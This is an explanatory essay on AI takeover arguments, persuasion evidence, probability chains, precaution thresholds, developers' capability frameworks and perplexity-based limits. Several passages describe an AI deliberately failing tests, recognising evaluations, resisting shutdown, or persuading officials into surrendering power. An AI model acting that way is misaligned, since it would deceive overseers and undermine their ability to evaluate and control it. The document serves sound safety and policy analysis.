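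The review is good evidence that academic authors often left their premises unsupported, but that doesn't make the premises false. It mostly uses words such as "many" to describe how common each fault was, so readers can't tell whether a problem affected 20 papers or 60. Some of the faults are also irrelevant to persuasion, since an AI wouldn't have to be conscious to persuade someone. The reviewers included only peer-reviewed articles, although they note that books, blogs and commentaries dominate this debate. Their search therefore left out much of the case that proponents make, and it was too early to include the persuasion experiments of 2025 and 2026.

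### Predicting the winner without the moves

Many proponents think critics ask for the wrong kind of evidence when they demand a detailed account of how an AI would win. They argue that one can predict the winner without predicting the moves, as in chess. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army, whose weapons the cavalry could not have described in advance.

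In both comparisons, we already know that one side is far stronger, because chess players have ratings based on past games and we know what modern weapons can do. We have no such record for persuading determined opponents. The closest evidence is the AI-box games, in which Yudkowsky, a human, won three out of five. If an AI regularly persuaded people who had strong reasons to resist, we could reasonably expect it to persuade others, even if nobody understood how. Without such results, proponents who use the chess comparison are assuming the superiority they need to show.

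A detailed scenario might not settle the matter either. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, takes the risk seriously but thinks that the arguments for and against it are both fairly weak. Nielsen blames this partly on three "persuasion paradoxes":

- The most convincing argument would describe a working route to extinction in detail, but publishing it would create a danger.
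- A strong enough argument would probably lead people to prevent the disaster it predicted.
- If a person can describe the whole route, it doesn't require superhuman intelligence.

All three apply to near-irresistible persuasion. If someone published a script that could talk any official into anything, criminals could use it. Officials would also learn to recognise it, so it might soon stop working. And if a person had written it, it wouldn't show that AI could do anything superhuman.

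The paradoxes are less of an obstacle to experiments than to written scenarios. Researchers don't need to know why an AI persuades people to measure how often it does, and they can publish the results while keeping most of the conversations private, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. So proponents of the persuasion premise could get much better evidence without giving anyone a method to copy. The paradoxes may explain why there is no convincing scenario, but there would also be none if the premise were false.

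In a 2025 talk, *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen attributes much of the disagreement to different thresholds for being convinced. Some people want direct proof of catastrophe, while others will rely partly on simple models and rough arguments. Nielsen compares this to climate science in the early twentieth century, when Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions about human-caused warming because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s, and the modern consensus formed in the 1980s and 1990s. Nielsen thinks arguments about superintelligence are still at the simple-model stage.

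Climate scientists had decades to improve their models as they gathered observations. Proponents of takeover arguments fear that there won't be time to do the same with AI, because conclusive proof might come too late. If the only conclusive demonstration of near-irresistible persuasion were an AI talking a government into surrendering power, nobody could use the result to prevent the takeover. This is a good reason to act before there is proof, but it doesn't justify acting without evidence. An experiment that gave people a strong incentive to resist an AI's persuasion would be informative long before an AI could win over a government.

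People have both dismissed real dangers and predicted disasters that didn't happen. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy told President Truman, "as an expert in explosives", that the atomic bomb would never go off. In the 1970s and 1980s, many people were just as sure that population growth would end in calamity, but better food production, birth control and urbanisation have mostly removed that danger.

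### Multiplying probabilities along a chain

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI will kill or disempower everyone. The estimate multiplies five probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| People build superintelligent AI agents | 90% |
| Ordinary training doesn't make them safe | 30% |
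| Better safety methods don't solve the problem either | 30% |
| People don't shut the technology down after a near miss | 40% |
| The AI is able to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |

The first and last steps correspond roughly to the two capability premises. Bentham's Bulldog largely accepts these, giving them a probability of 72% together. The overall probability is low because of the three steps in between, which concern what AI will tend to do and how people will respond.

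Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that such calculations commit the "multiple-stage fallacy". Yudkowsky had named the fallacy at the same institute about ten years earlier.

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky illustrates the fallacy with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each, which comes to 1.6%. After Trump passed four, the same method implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

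Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes that people make when they estimate an outcome's probability from a list of stages. They don't adjust their estimates for later stages enough to account for the earlier ones having succeeded. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. And they tend to choose middling probabilities, so they can make almost anything look unlikely by adding more stages.

The first mistake can greatly affect the persuasion premise. Suppose an AI needs five officials to agree to something dangerous, and there is a 10% chance that near-irresistible persuasion is possible. Each official has a 90% chance of giving in if it is possible and a 5% chance if it isn't. Each official's overall chance of giving in is then 13.5%. Multiplying the five officials' chances together gives about 1 in 22,000.

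But if the first two officials have given in, near-irresistible persuasion is probably possible, and the third official's chance of giving in is about 88%. The correct probability that all five give in is about 5.9%, roughly 1,300 times the naive answer. Almost all of that probability comes from the 10% chance that the ability exists, so that 10% estimate is the one worth debating.

Harms shows that a long chain can also exaggerate danger. Suppose someone guesses that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years. The chance of surviving all hundred years is about 37%, so a guess that sounds optimistic for a single year implies about a 63% chance of disaster over the century.

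Harms also accuses Bentham's Bulldog of counting some reasons for optimism twice and of leaving out other routes to disaster, such as "hyper-persuasive AIs" convincing humanity to hand over the world voluntarily. A commenter replies that if disaster requires several things to go wrong, preventing any one of them is enough to avoid it.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that people can also make the opposite mistake when they combine alternative routes. If an AI has ten independent ways to gain control, each with a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%. If someone instead gives each route 10% because that sounds modest, the combined chance rises to about 65%.

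In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Jeff Kaufman defends multiplying the probabilities of successive stages when people do it carefully. Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate of the chances of cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that each probability took the earlier stages into account, and that cryonics has one route that is much more likely than the others. But another commenter doubted that anyone could adjust about 30 successive estimates properly. If the early stages went surprisingly well, for instance, there would probably be a reason, such as the field becoming large and successful, and that would also improve the chances of the later stages.

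Multiplying conditional probabilities is mathematically valid, so the dispute is only about whether people can estimate them. A short list of steps can show where two people disagree, as it does with Bentham's Bulldog and Harms. The final probability is much less trustworthy, especially when one uncertain fact, such as whether near-irresistible persuasion is possible, affects several steps.

### How likely a danger must be to justify action

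Kraus concludes that Yudkowsky and Soares haven't proved their thesis, but adds that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. These positions are compatible because it can be reasonable to take precautions against something unlikely, as people do when they insure a house against fire.

Suppose a disaster has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. A precaution costs *C* and reduces the expected loss by a fraction *r*. Without the precaution, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the expected cost is *C* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. The precaution is therefore worth taking if

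*p* > *C* / (*Lr*)

If *C* is 1, *L* is 1,000 and *r* is 0.1, the precaution is worthwhile when the disaster has more than a 1% chance of happening. Someone who is 98% sure it won't happen should still take the precaution.

Here *p* is the probability of the disaster, not of the capability premise. If there is a 5% chance that AI will become nearly irresistible, and a 10% chance that this would lead to a takeover, *p* is 0.5%. The table uses invented costs and a loss of 1,000 to show which precautions would be justified at that probability.

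| Precaution | Cost | Reduction in expected loss | Worth taking if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three officials must approve any irreversible decision | 0.01 | 10% | 0.01% |
| The precaution in the example above | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| Worldwide ban on building more capable AI | 50 | 50% | 10% |

The same evidence about AI persuasion can be strong enough to justify one policy and much too weak to justify another. A critic can sensibly ask for strong evidence before a worldwide ban, but it would be a mistake to ask for equally strong evidence before a rule that imposes almost no burden.

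The reduction has to be realistic for the danger in question. Adding more people who must approve helps less the more persuasive the AI is. Requiring three approvals would be very effective against a moderately persuasive AI, as in the example of the three gatekeepers. But if the AI succeeded with each official 95% of the time, and their decisions were independent, it would persuade all three about 86% of the time, so the rule would reduce its chance of success by only about a tenth.

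People also disagree about how burdensome the precautions would be. According to the review in Reason, Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to monitor powerful computers, forbid anyone to own more than eight top AI chips without oversight, and be willing to bomb rogue data centres even at the risk of nuclear war. They say these measures wouldn't much affect most people's daily lives. The reviewer thinks they would put the world on a permanent wartime footing and sacrifice much of the benefit of AI. If the reviewer is right, *C* is much larger than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose, and *p* would also have to be larger to justify the measures.

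The main objection to the formula is that it seems to justify a precaution against any disaster, however far-fetched, if someone imagines a large enough loss. If *L* were a trillion instead of 1,000, the threshold would fall from 1% to one in 100 billion. Estimates that count everyone who might ever be born can easily reach that size. Bareis and colleagues criticise papers on existential risk for calculations that imply a duty to act, and want the debate to focus less on the maximum possible harm. They also point out that attention is limited, so concern about one speculative future takes resources from other problems.

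One reply is that a large *L* isn't enough, because *p* and *r* also need support. If someone makes up a threat, there is usually no reason to think a particular precaution would make it less likely rather than more likely, so the best estimate of *r* may be zero. Even with real threats, *r* can be negative. Nielsen argues that practical work on making AI systems behave well also makes them more attractive to customers and investors, which speeds up the development of dangerous ones. Precautions also compete for the same money and attention, so passing the test isn't enough if another precaution would prevent more harm with the same resources.

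This reply doesn't remove the problem entirely. With a large enough *L*, even a tiny and poorly supported *p* can outweigh everything else, and nobody can reliably tell a probability of one in a billion from one in a trillion. A sensible defender of the formula would therefore not use it with probabilities too small to estimate.

The case for cheap precautions against highly persuasive AI doesn't depend on such tiny probabilities. AI already out-persuades experts in some settings, and there is a plausible way for rules about approval to help. It's much harder to say whether *p* is above or below 1%, so it may be best to gather evidence before taking more expensive precautions. Even an experiment with tens of thousands of participants would cost far less than a worldwide ban.

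## How developers and governments decide that a dangerous capability is present

AI developers have to settle where the burden of proof lies, because each time they finish a model they must decide whether to release it and with what precautions. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a framework for these decisions. Each framework lists the abilities the company considers dangerous and the precautions it commits to taking if a model turns out to have them.

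### Thresholds and tests

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer promises to take extra precautions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets two, High and Critical. A model reaches High for cybersecurity if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws. It reaches Critical if, for example, it can develop working attacks on many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and during development as well for a Critical one.

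Developers can't test whether a model meets such a definition by letting it attack real power stations, so they test something similar. They may give it exam questions or have it attack a simulated network such as AISI's Zero Energy. They may also run an "uplift" trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Someone then has to judge what the result implies about the real harm.

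### An inability argument, step by step

An inability argument is a case that a system is safe because it cannot do the harm in question. If the argument works, the developer doesn't have to show that the model is well behaved or that its safeguards are hard to bypass. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as of May 2025, accepted this kind of argument. Anthropic could release a model if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds, or if the model had crossed a threshold but the required safeguards were in place.

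Suppose a developer wants to argue that a new model, M, can't break into a well-defended company network by itself. The claim has to specify who is using M and what resources they have. The developer might claim that nobody with $10,000 and publicly available tools could get M to complete such an intrusion.

For the test, the developer builds a simulated network with ten stages between the internet and the company's most valuable data. The developer switches off M's safeguards, so that testers don't mistake a refusal for a lack of skill, and runs the test 12 times. M never gets past stage 3.

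The developer then adds a margin for people who will get more out of M than its testers did. Attackers may have months instead of weeks, write better prompts, connect M to better tools or train it further on hacking. If such improvements took earlier models two stages further, M might reach stage 5. If the developer decided beforehand to add safeguards to any model that might reach stage 6, M falls one stage short, so the developer can release it without them.

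Recording how far M got is more informative than recording only whether it succeeded. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt would fail all 12 attempts about 54% of the time, but an attacker who ran it 50 times would have a 92% chance of getting in at least once. Those 50 runs would cost $8,400 at $168 each, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy.

Several discoveries would defeat the argument:

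- An outside team with better tools gets M to stage 6.
- Attackers can skip the stages that stopped M, for instance by buying a stolen password or doing those stages themselves.
- M did badly on purpose.
- The simulated network was harder to break into than the real ones it represents.

An inability argument also stops applying when the developer trains a better model. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy would have supported such an argument in the summer of 2026, but they gave no reassurance about the Astra models, which succeeded. And if the developer lets people download M, it can't withdraw the model later, so the margin has to cover every tool anyone might invent.

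### When nobody can rule a capability out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The safeguards included filters against requests for help with weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model. The relevant threshold concerned help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic added the safeguards because it could not clearly rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed this threshold, though it had done so for every earlier model. It had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold.

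One reason was an uplift trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who could also use Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. Writing a good plan is far short of acquiring a weapon, but the difference in scores made it hard to argue that the model provided no serious help.

OpenAI used the same standard in August 2026 for Astra, a model it had not yet released. After several days of internal tests and consultation with experts, the company announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

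This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under the opposite rule, a developer could release a model without safeguards until somebody showed that it was dangerous. The two rules give different results only when the evidence is unclear. This rule also gives developers a reason to test well, because weak tests can't rule the danger out, and the developer would then have to add safeguards that cost money and annoy customers. Under the opposite rule, developers benefit from weak tests, which rarely prove that a model is dangerous.

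The developer decides what counts as ruling out a capability, so the burden may be lighter than it seems. The rule also applies only to capabilities that have a threshold, and it is most useful when adequate safeguards exist. Filters that block customers' requests for help with weapons would do little against a model that tried to take control on its own initiative. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

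### Persuasion, cyber and AI research

The three companies draw their thresholds in different places. The table summarises their 2025 frameworks.

| Ability | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Anthropic (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Not tracked | Can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations | No threshold, because Anthropic considered the ability too poorly understood |
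| Cyber | High and Critical levels, as described above | Gives attackers enough help with major attacks to add severe harm | Under study, with no threshold |
| AI research | High: as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer. Critical: can fully automate AI research | Has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can replace any Google team working on AI at similar cost | Can replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Higher level: dramatically accelerates AI progress |

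OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The first version, from late 2023, also tracked persuasion, but OpenAI removed it in April 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI now tracks an ability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

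OpenAI instead addresses persuasion through rules for how its models should behave, restrictions on using its tools in political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. These measures may well prevent some harm, but none of them requires OpenAI to find out how persuasive a model could be at its best, which is what the capability premise is about. The experiments with debaters and canvassers have since shown that persuasion can be measured, so the case for leaving it out now depends mainly on whether it could cause severe harm, which is still disputed.

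By contrast, Google DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its framework in September 2025 and developed new tests for it, some with human participants, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still includes manipulation, but places it under misuse, together with weapons and cyberattacks. The framework covers misalignment, where an AI might act against people on its own, in a separate part with AI research. A test of manipulative ability is relevant to both dangers, but safeguards against customers who misuse a model won't necessarily stop the model from manipulating people on its own.

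OpenAI's framework also has "research categories", which are capabilities that might cause severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria for tracking. They include long-range autonomy, autonomous replication and deliberately doing badly on tests. Takeover arguments usually depend on the first two, which a model could hide by deliberately doing badly on tests. OpenAI is still developing tests for these categories.

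Anthropic has moved away from fixed thresholds. AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* says that the company had found it increasingly hard to tell when a model crosses one. Version 3.0 of its policy, released in February 2026, introduced regular risk reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has a section on external review of these reports and leaves the safety levels to an appendix. A written argument about overall risk can include evidence that doesn't fit a threshold, but it also gives the company more discretion, which makes the quality of the outside review very important.

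Governments have largely built on the companies' own frameworks. GovAI cites California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as examples. California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Unlike drug companies, they don't have to prove to an official that a product is safe before they release it. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May explaining how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU's Code of Practice.

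The EU code is stricter about persuasion than OpenAI's framework. Developers who sign the code must assess four risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI has signed, so it has to assess manipulation for the European market even though it doesn't track that risk in its own framework. Governments also do some testing themselves, as AISI did with Zero Energy, which gives them evidence that doesn't come from the developer.

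### What a failed or passed test shows

Failing a test is stronger evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability if models with that ability usually pass. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model has the ability. Models without it always fail the test, while models with it pass 60% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability falls only to about 15%. If models with the ability passed 95% of the time, the chance would fall to about 2%.

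Most tests are probably closer to the first kind. Testers try a limited number of tasks and prompts, which may miss an ability the model has. AISI reported in December 2026 that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in a test than in use. A model could also fail deliberately, although recognising a test doesn't by itself show that it did.

Passing a test is good evidence of the ability tested, but often weak evidence of what the model could do in the world. A model that breaks into a simulated network might fail against a real one, where a security team could notice the intrusion. The gap between test and real-world performance can be much larger for persuasion. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert persuasion in everyday use had a small fraction of the effect of a single open conversation.

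Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold is especially hard to test because it concerns high-stakes situations in which researchers can't ethically manipulate people. For example, the company has to infer a model's effect on a government minister from its effect on volunteers with a small bonus at stake.

A developer can sensibly add safeguards on such evidence, because they may be worthwhile even if the harm is unlikely. But crossing a company's threshold doesn't show that an AI could overpower humanity. OpenAI's Critical rating for GPT-6.2 Astra is strong evidence that AI is very good at hacking, but it isn't evidence that hacking is enough for a takeover, because OpenAI didn't design the threshold to measure that.

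### Limiting general ability instead

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits wouldn't require anyone to identify each dangerous ability in advance. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers could loosen the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved, but the burden would again be on them to prove that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

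Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. If it gives the correct tokens in a sample of *N* tokens the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, where *n* = *N*, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4 and a log-perplexity of about 1.39. Lower scores are better.

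OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), had argued for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, saying that modern AI gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict a vast amount of data. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, while OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 37% to more than 45%.

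New skills appeared over that seemingly small change, including expert-level hacking and solutions to open mathematical problems. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's prediction that more "transformative capabilities" will appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, though Pachocki doesn't know what they will be.

Dangerous capabilities might arrive soon. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Going from 0.80 to 0.70 would take about four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden change may come from how OpenAI measured it, and the company admits that its test sample is small.

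A more basic weakness of perplexity as a limit is that it measures only pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Developers later use reinforcement learning to teach the model to solve problems, write code and follow instructions. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own scores on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable.

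OpenAI's models support the objection. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, a gap due largely to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that text-prediction scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit set at GPT-4's text-prediction score would have allowed nearly all the progress made in that time.

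Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this gap using models that anyone can download. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as among the best downloadable reasoning models overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Lorica reports from Anthropic's reply that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems.

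Companies' scores are also hard to compare because models split words into tokens differently. Suppose two models both give the correct next word a probability of one in four. If the first treats the word as one token, its perplexity is 4. If the second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, although its prediction is no better. Davidmanheim says that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Scoring per character would remove this particular problem.

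A developer could also cheat by making a capable model's perplexity look high. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would catch that trick but might miss a subtler one. Developers might also save up better training methods while the limit lasted, then advance very quickly once it ended.

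Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because even a temporary delay gives people more time to prepare and developers could improve the rule later. They would prefer it to limit new training methods and to include an independent judge. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

Perplexity also can't directly show how far an AI exceeds people. In 2022, language models were already better than people at predicting the next token but much worse at most other things. Anyone setting a limit on perplexity would therefore need a separate way to work out which scores correspond to which abilities. Perplexity may predict persuasiveness only weakly, because AISI found that persuasiveness doesn't depend mainly on a model's size.

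### Linking test results to takeover scenarios

The website TakeOverBench tries to connect measured abilities directly to takeover. Its scenario *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* describes an AI that uses communication, social engineering and long-range planning to get its way. Beside it, the site lists the dangerous abilities the scenario requires and charts how AI's abilities have changed over time. TakeOverBench claims that scenarios like this one "become possible" once AI systems have the listed abilities, but it does not claim to predict how a takeover would happen.

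This is more useful than a story alone because a critic can dispute a particular ability or ask for a better test of it. It would also let people notice if several abilities were improving together.

But the claim is a version of premise 2, that the listed abilities are enough, and a chart of test scores can't establish that. "Possible" could mean anything from not ruled out to likely. A scenario also requires a particular level of each ability, and nobody knows whether an AI that scores 90%, or even 100%, on a persuasion test could manipulate a government. The AI's chance of success also depends on its opponents. It would change if governments required three officials to approve a decision or had loyal AI systems of their own, but the AI's test score would stay the same.

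None of the sources listed under the persuasion scenario tests whether an AI with the listed abilities could defeat people who were trying to stop it. The sources are Anthropic's report of a cyber-espionage campaign, a news story in which Vladimir Putin predicts that the leader in AI will rule the world, a philosophical article on manipulation, and a paper on why AI systems might develop harmful goals.
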